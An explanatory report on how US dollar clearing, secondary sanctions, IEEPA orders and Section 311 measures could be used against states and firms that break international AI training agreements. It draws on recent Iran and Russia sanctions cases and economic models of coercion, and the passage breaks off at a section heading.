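# Secondary sanctions and dollar leverage against states and firms that break AI agreements

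## How dollar clearing works and what secondary sanctions add

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government threatens to impose on foreign banks, firms or officials for dealing with a sanctioned party, even when the dealings have no link to that government. The United States relies on them more than any other state does, and it can do so mainly because of the dollar. Banks in most countries need dollars to pay for their customers' trade, and they usually access them through accounts at US banks. A foreign bank that lost those accounts would lose much of its international business, so foreign banks will often drop a sanctioned customer to keep their accounts.

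US administrations have used this threat over nuclear programmes, terrorism and war. Several researchers now name economic sanctions as a way to enforce an AI agreement, meaning an international commitment to limit or verify the development or use of advanced AI. As of October 2026, no treaty that caps the training of AI systems is in force, so any account of how dollar leverage would work against a violator (the state, company or laboratory that breaks such an agreement) has to extrapolate from older cases.

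### One payment from São Paulo to Jakarta

Suppose a food company in São Paulo buys $10 million of palm oil from an exporter in Jakarta. Neither company is American, but the contract sets the price in dollars, as commodity contracts usually do. The buyer's Brazilian bank and the seller's Indonesian bank have no accounts at the US central bank, so each uses a correspondent account, which is an account one bank holds at another to make payments in a currency or country it can't access directly. The Brazilian bank has its account at Bank A in New York, and the Indonesian bank has one at Bank B, also in New York.

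1. The Brazilian bank debits its customer and sends Bank A an instruction over SWIFT, a Belgium-based network that carries messages between banks. The message gives the amount, the payer, the payee and the route. It moves no money.
2. Bank A checks the names against US sanctions lists and takes $10 million off the Brazilian bank's correspondent account.
3. Bank A pays Bank B through one of two US systems, Fedwire or CHIPS.
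4. Bank B makes its own checks, adds $10 million to the Indonesian bank's correspondent account and sends word to Jakarta.
5. The Indonesian bank credits the exporter.

No dollars travel to Indonesia. The exporter ends up with a claim on its own bank, and that bank ends up with a larger claim on Bank B. Steps 2 to 4 are dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, and all of them take place on ledgers in the United States. Losing SWIFT and losing a correspondent account therefore have different effects. A bank cut off from SWIFT can send its instructions another way, with some trouble, but if it loses its correspondent account, it has nowhere to send them unless another bank agrees to pass its payments through.

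The Federal Reserve owns Fedwire. To make a payment, Bank A instructs its Reserve Bank to debit Bank A's account and credit Bank B's. The transfer is "immediate, final, and irrevocable", according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services* description. Fedwire settles each payment individually and in full, so Bank A needs the whole $10 million available. Transfers averaged more than $4.7 trillion a day, according to a 2025 Federal Reserve release carried by Business Wire. The release also announced a new message format that carries more data about each payment, which should make it easier for a bank to see whose money it is handling.

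CHIPS (unrelated to computer chips) is the private-sector alternative, owned and run by the Clearing House Payments Company (Federal Register, 2025). It lets banks settle payments with less cash. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, CHIPS can release both payments while only $10 million changes hands. CHIPS averaged $2.21 trillion a day over the first 83 business days of 2026, up from $2.01 trillion in 2025 (The Clearing House, *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics*, 2026).

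These totals do not measure how much of the world's trade passes through New York. CHIPS carries both domestic and cross-border payments, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026), and Fedwire also carries many purely domestic payments. Adding the two totals would count some money twice, because CHIPS members fund their positions over Fedwire.

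For sanctions, the number of gateways matters more than payment totals. CHIPS had 52 participants in 2011 and has 42 now, while its average daily value has grown by more than a third. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) uses data on correspondent relationships to map which banks worldwide can reach which others in each currency. It finds that the dollar and euro networks have the broadest reach, and that both also depend on a small number of hubs in the United States and Europe. A government with authority over these hubs can affect thousands of banks by giving orders to a few.

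Some dollar payments never touch the United States, although people often write that all of them do. If the food company and the exporter both held dollar accounts at one bank in Singapore, that bank could settle the bill by changing two entries in its own books, and no bank in New York would see it. Hong Kong has had its own clearing system for dollar payments since 2000, in which local banks settle across accounts at HSBC. People can also pay in banknotes.

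These exceptions are narrower than they look, though. The Singapore bank owes its depositors dollars, and when they pay someone elsewhere it needs dollars of its own, which it normally holds at a US bank. HSBC has a US subsidiary and a large dollar business that it would not risk for one customer in Hong Kong. So even when an offshore payment escapes US jurisdiction, secondary sanctions can put pressure on the bank that handles it.

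### The same sale with and without a US link

Bank A and Bank B are US persons, and US law forbids US persons from providing services to a sanctioned party. It also forbids anyone, anywhere, from causing a US person to do so. A foreign company that takes dollars from a sanctioned customer can therefore break US law while operating entirely abroad, because its payment causes a New York bank to provide a prohibited service.

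Enforcement cases can be quite small. In 2023 Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai, agreed to pay $332,500 to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. The company had shipped tobacco from India to North Korea. The goods never came near US territory, and the customer paid through intermediaries outside the United States, but the payments were in dollars and US banks cleared them. Some international lawyers think this link is far too weak to support a penalty. The US government treats it as ordinary territorial jurisdiction, and foreign banks mostly plan as if the government's view will prevail.

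Suppose a state-backed laboratory has broken an AI agreement, and OFAC has placed it under blocking sanctions, which freeze its US assets and ban dealings with it. A Malaysian firm then sells the laboratory $20 million of cooling equipment for a data centre.

In the first version, the laboratory pays in dollars through New York. Primary sanctions apply because they bind the sanctioning state's own persons and cover transactions that touch its territory or its banks. If the New York bank notices the laboratory's name, it must freeze the money. If nobody notices and the payment goes through, the Malaysian firm and its bank may face a fine, on the same reasoning that applied to the tobacco company.

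In the second version, the laboratory pays in UAE dirhams, from a bank in Dubai to a bank in Kuala Lumpur. The equipment contains no US parts or technology, and no American is involved in the deal. Primary sanctions therefore do not apply, and the Malaysian bank has broken no US prohibition and probably no Malaysian one either.

Secondary sanctions target this second version. If a statute or an executive order gives it the power, the US government can make the Malaysian bank choose between serving the laboratory's suppliers and keeping its correspondent accounts in New York. The bank is a third party that deals with the violator. The United States is threatening to withdraw access that the bank needs for its other customers, rather than fining it for the dirham payment. If the bank earns $5 million a year from the laboratory's suppliers and $400 million from its dollar business, it has reason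 to give up the suppliers as soon as it puts the chance of losing the dollar business within the year above one in eighty.

A careful violator can avoid primary sanctions by avoiding the dollar. This does not work against secondary sanctions if the firms and banks it deals with need dollars for other business. But secondary sanctions have a political drawback, because a country such as Malaysia has to accept that a foreign government has decided what a Malaysian bank may do in dirhams.

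Even a successful threat rarely cuts a target off completely. Matvos and Neiman found that the sanctions of 2021 to 2025 severed correspondent relationships, but the sanctioned banks often kept some access to the major currencies through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. In countries where sanctions grew sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost connections to Western networks, probably because their correspondents preferred to avoid the risk. This is good evidence about which banks can still reach each other, but it does not settle how much money flows through the longer chains or at what cost. For an AI programme with a few large bills to pay, the amount and cost could matter more than the number of links.

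### What AI-agreement proposals say about penalties

The laboratory could be sanctioned for breaking an agreement like the one drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a system) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new runs well below today's frontier.

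Other proposals set different compute thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found a ten-thousandfold range, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is the processing power that AI systems need, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres.

To enforce its limit on training, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The draft also prohibits some kinds of AI research. A violator might therefore be a company that trains above the limit, a government that turns inspectors away, or an owner of undeclared chips. These breaches would leave different financial traces. Refusing an inspection involves no purchase, and a chip purchase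 just over the threshold need not look unusual to a bank, since sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, about a seventh of the average CHIPS payment.

The proposals cover penalties only briefly. Scher and colleagues write that enforcement would "start with standard tools of international pressure such as diplomacy and economic sanctions", and that states could then escalate to directly disrupting the violator's development. They also see sanctions as a way to bring in states that refuse to join. But the main text does not specify which sanctions they mean, whether these would reach third parties, or what the violator would have to do to get them lifted. It is also unclear how the coalition would act against one of its own leaders. The draft gives authority to an executive council that would begin with only the United States and China as members, so it could not easily condemn either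 of them.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. To study how an agreement should end, he assumes a pact between the NATO states and China in which violations "might lead to sanctions" or go to the United Nations Security Council. He also assumes that material penalties would be a minor factor for the great powers, which would comply chiefly to protect their reputations. He offers no evidence on sanctions to support this, but it is a reasonable warning, because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution and a penalty that works on a small state may have little effect on a large one.

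The proposals that do go into detail usually rely on trade or hardware for leverage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme in which an international body would certify states that meet AI safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This resembles a secondary sanction in that a state's own standing depends on how it treats others, but it works through the AI market rather than through banks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives seizing illicit chips and fining data centres as examples of punishment after the fact. It lists mechanisms from chip registries to export controls, but no financial sanctions. It does apply one idea from banking, the know-your-customer check, to buyers of compute.

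The preference for hardware makes sense while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. But seizing chips or fining a data centre requires authority over the place where they are located, so neither works against a violator that has already installed the chips on its own territory. The violator may still need foreign suppliers, cloud services, insurance and spare parts, and dollar pressure would have to work through the banks of the firms that provide them.

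Only the United States can use access to the dollar to make others cut off a violator. China has no equivalent tool against an American laboratory, which is a problem for an agreement that the two are supposed to lead together. Timing is also a problem. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke, so pressure that takes years to build up could arrive after the forbidden training run has finished. The threat would also have to last, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that may continue for decades. Matvos and Neiman found that, outside the most heavily sanctioned economies, the average shift from the dollar to the yuan was minimal from 2021 to 2025, but five years of data cannot show whether the threat will still work in 2045.

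## Working out which third parties can be pressured

A threat to close correspondent accounts works only on banks that need them. Anyone enforcing an AI agreement this way would have to estimate how badly each of the violator's banks and suppliers needs the dollar and how much it earns from the violator. Some would drop the violator at the first warning, while others do too little dollar business for any warning to change their behavior.

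### Hubs and the states that control them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of where this power comes from. It starts with the shape of economic networks, in which a few banks have far more connections than the rest. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a new bank gains most by connecting to a bank that already reaches many others, which makes that bank more attractive to the next newcomer. Farrell and Newman call these well-connected points hubs. Leaving a hub is hard because a bank that wants to use a different one has to persuade the banks it deals with to move too.

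In the 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Other American and European banks worried about depending on it, so they built SWIFT together. SWIFT then became a much larger hub than the one they had wanted to avoid, growing from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could observe every inmate. The state can also deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for how they use it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In the palm-oil example, the US government can order Bank A in New York to hand over its record of the payment or to refuse the payment.

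These two uses can conflict. Once the United States cuts off a violator's banks, their payments move to routes that US officials can't see. Inspectors who still need evidence of a forbidden training run might therefore want the accounts left open for a while.

A state can use its control of a hub only if its domestic institutions allow it to. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing bank messaging with the internet. The United States and its allies had the legal means to take data from SWIFT and to cut banks off from it, as long as they agreed. Much internet traffic also passes through the United States, and the government could collect information from it, but no US institution had the power to cut other countries off from the internet. Similarly, control of dollar clearing would do little to enforce an AI agreement until US law allowed the government to act on a breach.

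Farrell and Newman argued against a more optimistic view of globalisation. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that networks have several possible hubs, that dependence is usually mutual and that gaps between the less connected points fill in over time. Anne-Marie Slaughter described a web with so many paths that power comes mostly from working with others.

In payments, the evidence on concentration favours Farrell and Newman. A research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute on Matvos and Neiman's work reports each bank's PageRank, roughly the chance that a random walk through the network arrives at that bank. The top ten banks have 77 percent of the total in the dollar network, compared with 51 percent for the euro and 52 percent for the yuan.

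But Keohane and Nye may still be right about the longer run. Before 1914, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that world trade relied on and planned to use it against its enemies, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Dependence can also give weaker states leverage of their own, as Stacie Goddard discusses in her chapter of *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, eds., 2020). China's control of rare earths is the obvious example for AI, since chipmakers need them.

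### Why leverage falls faster than market share

Farrell and Newman explain why the United States can shut a bank out, but they don't give a way to calculate how much the bank would lose. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) does, using a model of a dominant state, or hegemon. In the model, the hegemon makes each foreign firm choose between meeting its demands and losing access to everything the hegemon controls. The firm complies if it would lose less by complying than by being cut off.

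The cost of losing access depends on two numbers. One is w, the share of the service that the hegemon controls. The other is the elasticity of substitution s, which measures how easily users can replace one supplier with another. If s is above 1, a cut-off multiplies the cost of the service by

(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

With s = 3, this is the square root of 1/(1 − w). If the hegemon controls 80 percent of the service, the user has to rely on the suppliers that used to provide the other 20 percent, and the service costs about 2.2 times as much (the square root of five).

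This matches the paper's formula, except that the paper applies it only to services bought from abroad. Clayton and colleagues also use a much lower elasticity for finance, 1.78, which makes a cut-off far more damaging. But users can turn to banks at home. The table's last column allows for this, using the paper's settings and a hypothetical country that buys a tenth of its financial services abroad.

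| Share the hegemon controls | Cost of foreign services, s = 3 | Cost of foreign services, s = 1.78 | Cost of all financial services, s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 times | 47 times | up 59% |
| 80% | 2.2 times | 7.9 times | up 26% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | up 10% |

The exact figures depend heavily on s, which economists find hard to estimate. But in every column, when the hegemon's share falls from 95 to 80 percent, it loses at least half of its leverage, even though it has lost less than a sixth of its market.

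Even a small rival can therefore weaken US power considerably. According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a Chinese alternative that grew from 1 to 10 percent of the market would take away a disproportionate part of that power, and further Chinese gains would matter less and less. With s = 3, the cost multiplier drops from 10 to 3.2 as US control falls from 99 to 90 percent, but only from 3.2 to 2.2 as control falls to 80 percent.

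Their example is Russia, which after 2014 developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It probably did help, but Russia also kept earning a lot from oil and gas, so it's hard to say how much the payment systems contributed.

There are several reasons to be careful with the formula:

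- The highest shares belong to a coalition. The United States and its allies together often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a country imports, but this counts the euro area, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and others. If they stayed out, w would be lower.
- "Finance" in the data includes insurance and lending, so the shares do not measure dollar clearing on its own.
- The model gives users time to rearrange their business. In the first weeks after a cut-off the damage could be much worse.
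- It also assumes that the remaining suppliers will take new customers at the old price. If those suppliers are Chinese banks that need dollars themselves, they may refuse, and then the United States controls more of the market than its share suggests.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* also charts US power over a set of countries using 2019 data, and among them that power is weakest over China. Large economies can replace more of what they lose with domestic services. This is a problem for an AI agreement because China is one of the most likely places for a violator that the United States would want to punish to be based.

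*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that the same three economists take as given the hegemon's ability to do more damage than it suffers, and do not look for the origins of that ability in the network. For finance, Farrell and Newman explain much of where it comes from.

Clayton and colleagues recommend restraint because countries that expect the hegemon to use its power unpredictably build alternatives, and the first few alternatives weaken it the most. A hegemon can therefore gain by committing itself to rules. An AI agreement with clear triggers for sanctions might be such a commitment, although it would reassure few people if Washington kept threatening the same sanctions in unrelated disputes.

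### One bank's decision

The formula describes the cost to a whole country or industry, but sanctions officials also need to predict what a particular bank will do. The model's choice between complying and losing access is a good starting point, though in practice the bank may defy Washington without getting caught, and its own government may punish it for obeying.

Let V be the bank's yearly profit from the violator's business and H the penalty it expects at home if it drops that business. Let p be the extra chance, over the year, that the United States cuts the bank off because it stayed, and D the value of the dollar access it would then lose. The bank keeps the violator as a customer if

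V + H > p × D

Suppose a large bank earns $20 million a year from the violator and faces no penalty at home. Its dollar access is worth $5 billion, and it sees a 2 percent chance of losing that access if it keeps the business. The expected loss is $100 million, so the bank drops the violator. It would do so at any risk above 0.4 percent, which is why a phone call from the US Treasury can be enough to make it leave.

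A regional bank earns $5 million from the violator, and its dollar access is worth $2 million. If it sees a 20 percent chance of being cut off, its expected loss is $400,000, so it keeps doing business with the violator. Better intelligence or a stronger warning would not change this, because even if the bank were certain to lose its dollar access, it would still come out $3 million ahead.

Now suppose the large bank's government passes a law against obeying US sanctions, and the bank expects a $150 million penalty if it leaves. Staying is now worth $170 million against an expected loss of $100 million, so the bank stays. The United States can still get the bank to leave by raising the perceived risk from 2 percent to just over 3.4 percent. But it would be pushing the bank to break its own country's law, and it would have to be ready to carry out the threat against a very large institution.

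The violator could keep the large bank in the original example by adding a little more than $80 million a year to the bank's profit. That is about 2 percent on top of $4 billion of payments for chips and data centres. A state that badly wanted the AI system might pay this, provided the higher fees did not draw attention to the account and raise p. The sanctions may therefore raise a rich violator's costs without stopping it.

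Banks have only a rough idea of p, and many would not accept even a small chance of a loss that could destroy them, whereas the rule assumes they compare averages. They often over-comply, meaning they refuse lawful business because it is close to a sanctions risk. This makes the threat stronger than the rule predicts, but it also hurts customers who have nothing to do with the violator.

### How sanctions changed banks' connections

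Matvos and Neiman provide the best evidence so far of how banks respond. They combined US, EU and UK sanctions lists with their data on correspondent links, and compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned banks in the same country. Most of the sanctioned banks were Russian.

The share of targeted banks with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before sanctions to 28 percent afterwards, according to the Becker Friedman Institute brief. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 percent, and the share with a pound correspondent from 53 to 9 percent. These figures leave out banks that reported no correspondents, so the full loss may have been larger.

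The connections that survived were also worse. The targeted banks' dollar correspondents' combined share of the dollar network's total PageRank fell from about 12 percent to about 3 percent, mainly because the big US clearing banks had left. Among sanctioned banks that kept some dollar access, payments to banks in their main trading partners needed about a third more steps. Each extra bank in the chain makes its own checks, ties up money in advance, and might fail before passing the payment on.

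The most useful finding for secondary sanctions is that when Washington sanctioned a bank, European and Asian banks stopped clearing dollars for it too. The European response is hard to interpret because the EU and Britain often sanctioned the same banks. Many Asian governments did not, so fear of losing access to the dollar is a more likely explanation for the Asian banks' response. The sanctioned banks also lost some of their yuan correspondents, so Chinese banks were evidently not all eager to replace the American ones. This counts against the idea that an alternative with a modest market share is enough to protect a target.

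The unsanctioned banks that lost Western connections were in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia. Many of them turned to the yuan instead of taking over their sanctioned rivals' dollar business. In 2021, more than 80 percent of the shortest routes from Belarusian banks to foreign institutions used the dollar or the euro, and almost none used the yuan. By 2025, less than half used the dollar or the euro, and about 20 percent used the yuan, more than the dollar's share. Matvos and Neiman still found a shift to the yuan after accounting for changes in trade with China.

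The study compares sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones, so if the unsanctioned banks were also losing Western connections, the gap between the two groups understates the total damage. Russia was also at war for most of the period, so some correspondent banks may have left for reasons that had little to do with penalties.

An AI programme that makes only a few large payments may need only one working bank. Of the sanctioned banks that still had any correspondent banks, more than a quarter had one for dollars. A laboratory buying one large shipment of chips could probably tolerate a payment route with a third more steps.

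### Large and small banks in China

The difference between the large bank and the regional bank in the examples matters a great deal in China. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *Las sanciones de Trump contra Irán tienen un problema con China*, argues that China's biggest banks are not the main obstacle to enforcing US sanctions. They operate around the world and need access to dollars and correspondent accounts, which is worth far more to them than any business with sanctioned Iranians. Former US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made much the same point.

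In 2022, two Chinese banks pulled back from financing Russian trade even though Beijing officially rejected US secondary sanctions. In the first week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, offshore units of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China stopped issuing dollar letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) for purchases of Russian commodities. Some customers could still get credit in renminbi if senior managers approved. The Bank of China also restricted its financing, and its Singapore branch stopped funding oil deals that involved Russian companies.

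Liu considers the thousands of small Chinese banks a harder problem. China's central bank counted more than 3,800 urban and rural banks and credit cooperatives in 2023. Many have little exposure to the dollar, so they have little to lose from sanctions. When the United States threatened Chinese banks with secondary sanctions in 2024, Russian companies increasingly turned to small regional ones with few Western ties, and the hypothetical regional bank would have taken their business too.

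A small bank may also not know whom it is serving. Iran's oil money often moves through front companies, and a Chinese bank may see only a payment from a trading firm in Hong Kong to another firm in Dubai. To find the connection, the bank would have to investigate its own customers, and a small bank has little reason to pay for that work, especially when it might lose a customer as a result. Large banks are now in a harder position too, because a Chinese order has forbidden compliance with US sanctions on five refineries since May 2026, so H is no longer zero for business the order covers.

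The United States could try to pressure a small bank through a larger one. If the small bank sends its foreign payments through a big Chinese bank, the big bank would risk losing extensive access to dollars over a relationship that may earn it very little. This would work less well against payments that stay inside China. If a Chinese laboratory bought Chinese chips in renminbi, the United States would have few foreign banks to threaten.

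A hegemon can also pressure a government instead of its banks. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) compares the two approaches. If several banks use a payment system that avoids the dollar, each bank that leaves makes the system less useful for the others. No bank considers that harm when it decides whether to give in, but the government does, so the hegemon can often get more by threatening the banks one at a time than by threatening the government.

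That advantage disappears if the banks the hegemon wants to influence are not the ones that depend on it. The hegemon can instead use its power over a country's large banks to get the government to order regional banks to drop a customer, because the government wants to protect the large banks' dollar access. In the model, this approach is the better choice when the hegemon cares strongly about stopping the activity, as it presumably would if a laboratory were training a dangerous AI system.

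The model describes a small country, and the approach might well work in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the government could decide a foreign laboratory was not worth the trouble. It is much less promising when the laboratory belongs to the state that would have to order it to stop. If Beijing were backing the forbidden training run, it would have to weigh its large banks' dollar access against a programme it had already chosen to protect.

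## Choosing the legal measure

Once US officials know which of a violator's banks and suppliers depend on the dollar, they must decide how hard to press those firms and under which law. Their options range from a private letter to a freeze on all of a bank's US assets. Congress wrote none of these powers with AI in mind, so enforcing an AI agreement would mean stretching an existing law or passing a new one.

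| Measure | Legal basis | Finding required | Speed | Route to reversal | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning letter | Ordinary official powers | None | Days | Officials drop the matter | Few, but the bank may ignore it |
| Public advisory | Anti-money-laundering law, for advice to US banks | None against a named bank | Days or weeks | Revision or withdrawal | Banks drop lawful customers who fit the warning signs |
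| Blocking a small intermediary | Emergency powers and an executive order | Work in a named sector, or material support for a listed party | Immediate | Petition to OFAC, or a lawsuit | The violator finds a replacement |
| Limits on a bank's correspondent accounts | Executive order or statute | The bank knowingly handled a significant transaction for a listed party | Immediate | OFAC lifts the limits | Harm to the bank's other customers |
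| Section 311 exclusion | USA PATRIOT Act | Reasonable grounds to call the bank a "primary money laundering concern" | Final rule in months or years | Withdrawal or repeal, or a lawsuit | A run on the bank |
| Full blocking of a bank | Emergency powers and an executive order | Same as for a small intermediary | Immediate, often with a short period to wind down business | Petition to OFAC, or a lawsuit | Frozen deposits and a dispute with the bank's government |

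The speeds run from the day the government acts, and investigators may have spent years on the case before that.

The milder measures need little proof because they leave the decision to the bank, but they can still hurt innocent people. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes an alert that asked US financial institutions to look for Iranian abuse of religious charities and gave them a list of warning signs. A cautious bank might respond by closing a charity's account. An alert about AI chips could make banks just as wary of universities.

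Officials often combine measures. In December 2026, OFAC blocked one employee of a Dubai branch of United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank, for allegedly helping Iranian networks set up front companies. The same day, the Treasury proposed excluding all the bank's branches in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from correspondent banking, according to Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets UAE Branches Of Pakistan-Based Bank*.

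### Emergency powers and whole sectors

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest and ban dealings in it, if the property or the people involved are under US jurisdiction. An executive order sets out whom the Treasury may add to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and on what grounds.

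The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. A lapse can end a whole sanctions programme, as happened with Ethiopia in September 2026, according to Legal 500's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026).

A president could probably declare an emergency over a dangerous training run abroad without waiting for Congress. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over the development of advanced technologies, including AI, in countries of concern. His order restricted US investment in those countries but created no secondary sanctions.

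IEEPA has two gaps that would matter for an AI agreement. It doesn't let the president freeze the assets of a purely American laboratory, so Washington would need a different law to do that. It also exempts "information or informational materials", and courts relied on this exemption in 2020 to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A sanctioned laboratory's published papers would probably be exempt, and its lawyers might argue that openly released model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are exempt too.

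Executive Order 13902, which President Trump signed in January 2020, shows how an IEEPA order can reach foreigners who have no connection to the United States. It lets the Treasury name sectors of the Iranian economy. In August 2026 the Treasury added aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology, at the start of a campaign against Iran called Operation Economic Outcast. Naming a sector blocks nobody by itself, but it lets OFAC do three things:

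1. It can block anyone who operates in the sector, or who knowingly takes part in a significant transaction for goods or services used in connection with it.
2. It can block anyone who gives material support, goods or services to a party listed in the first step.
3. It can limit the correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for a listed party.

The law firm Cleary points out that all of this can apply to business with no US parties, US goods or dollar payments. OFAC has not yet defined what it means to operate in the new sectors. In other programmes, its definitions have included production, sales, financing and procurement.

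Miller & Chevalier's *Operation Economic Outcast against Iran* argues that the announcement was mainly a signal. OFAC listed about 60 people, companies and ships that day but based none of the listings on the five new sectors. The law firm thinks this gave companies time to leave Iran before they became targets.

If the Treasury named the advanced-AI sector of a violator's country in a similar order, the Malaysian firm that sold cooling equipment for dirhams would be at risk immediately, even if OFAC had not yet listed the laboratory. Officials would not have to prove that the laboratory had broken the agreement. But the order would also threaten the suppliers of every other laboratory in the country, so laboratories that had respected the training limit would have less reason to keep doing so. Such an order would work better against a government that rejected the agreement altogether than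 against a single company that broke it.

### The case against Banque Misr's UAE branches

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank by giving orders to US banks, without freezing the foreign bank's property. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, can find that a foreign bank is "of primary money laundering concern" and then choose from five special measures. The first four make US banks collect or report more information, and the fifth bans correspondent accounts or puts conditions on them.

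On 28 August 2026 FinCEN proposed a ban against the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) alleges that 103 suspected Iranian front companies moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of this came in the last twelve months of that period, so the average flow had already fallen to $43 million a month, from roughly $71 million a month in the first eighteen months.

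The notice discloses little of its evidence. It gives three of the companies as examples, and their payments add up to just over $62 million, about 3 percent of the total. One of them, Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, moved $29 million through the branches between March and July 2025. OFAC did not list it until July 2026, so the bank could not have caught the payments by checking names against the sanctions list.

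Section 311 requires only "reasonable grounds", whether or not the bank knew what it was doing, while a limit on correspondent accounts under Executive Order 13902 requires that the bank knew. Section 311 is therefore easier to use against a bank with careless controls.

FinCEN also had to consult the State Department, the Justice Department and bank regulators, and to consider the branches' legitimate business. It assumed that some of their business was lawful, acknowledged that it could not tell how much, and decided that the risk outweighed the lawful business. It rejected the information-gathering measures because US banks would only have recorded the names of the front companies.

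Under the proposed rule, US banks would have to:

- refuse correspondent accounts to the branches, which now have three;
- take reasonable steps to stop payments involving the branches that arrive through another foreign bank's account;
- apply special checks to their foreign correspondent accounts, and warn any bank they believe is serving the branches.

The last two requirements extend the threat to third parties. If a bank in Nairobi made dollar payments for the branches, its New York correspondent would have to warn the Nairobi bank that it could lose its own account. The paperwork would cost US banks little. FinCEN estimates eight hours at each of 128 institutions, or about $130,000 in total in the first year. Foreign banks and the branches' customers would bear most of the cost, but the estimate doesn't include their share.

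The comment period closed on 1 October. EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026) reported that FinCEN had not issued a final rule by 13 October. On 6 November, Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal.

The UAE acted before the final rule. Its central bank ordered an urgent forensic examination the day after the announcement, according to American Banker's *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*. Khaleej Times' *National Bank of Egypt to take over Banque Misr’s UAE branches* (2026) reports that on 22 September Banque Misr and the National Bank of Egypt, another state-owned bank, said the UAE central bank had given preliminary approval for the National Bank to take over the branches.

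The sale could leave the rule with nothing to apply to, because it covers Banque Misr's operations in the UAE and the bank would no longer have any there. Washington would have obtained an investigation and a change of owner without issuing a final rule, and Egypt would have kept a banking business in the UAE. Iran may not have lost much, though, since its front companies could have accounts at other banks.

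OFAC could have blocked the branches at once, but FinCEN proposed a rule instead. Mondaq's *Treasury Uses Financial Diplomacy To Increase Pressure On Iran* suggests that Washington wanted to give Egypt and the UAE, two friendly governments, time to fix the problem. It also notes that Banque Misr is Egypt's second-largest bank and that harsher sanctions could have damaged the country's economy.

A week later OFAC fully blocked Golden Global Bank, a Turkish investment bank that the Treasury accused of handling "tens of millions of dollars" for an Iranian military force. Customers and other banks had 15 days to wind down their dealings with it. The bank linked to far less money got the harsher measure. Since Turkey is also a US ally, the most likely reason is that blocking a smaller bank carried less risk. A large bank that served an AI violator might well get the milder measure too.

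A final Section 311 rule can also come too late for an AI agreement. FinCEN took about five months to finish its rule on Al-Huda Bank, from the proposal's publication on 31 January (Federal Register, *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Al-Huda Bank*, 2024) to 26 June (ABA Banking Journal, *FinCEN takes action against Iraqi bank*, 2024). The fastest data-centre construction that Finke cites took four months.

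Excluding a bank from the US financial system takes even longer when the bank challenges the measure in court. In July 2014, FinCEN first proposed to exclude FBME Bank, which did most of its business in Cyprus. A US judge blocked the final rule in August 2015, and FinCEN had to reopen the comment period that November before it issued another final rule in 2016.

### When a proposal is enough

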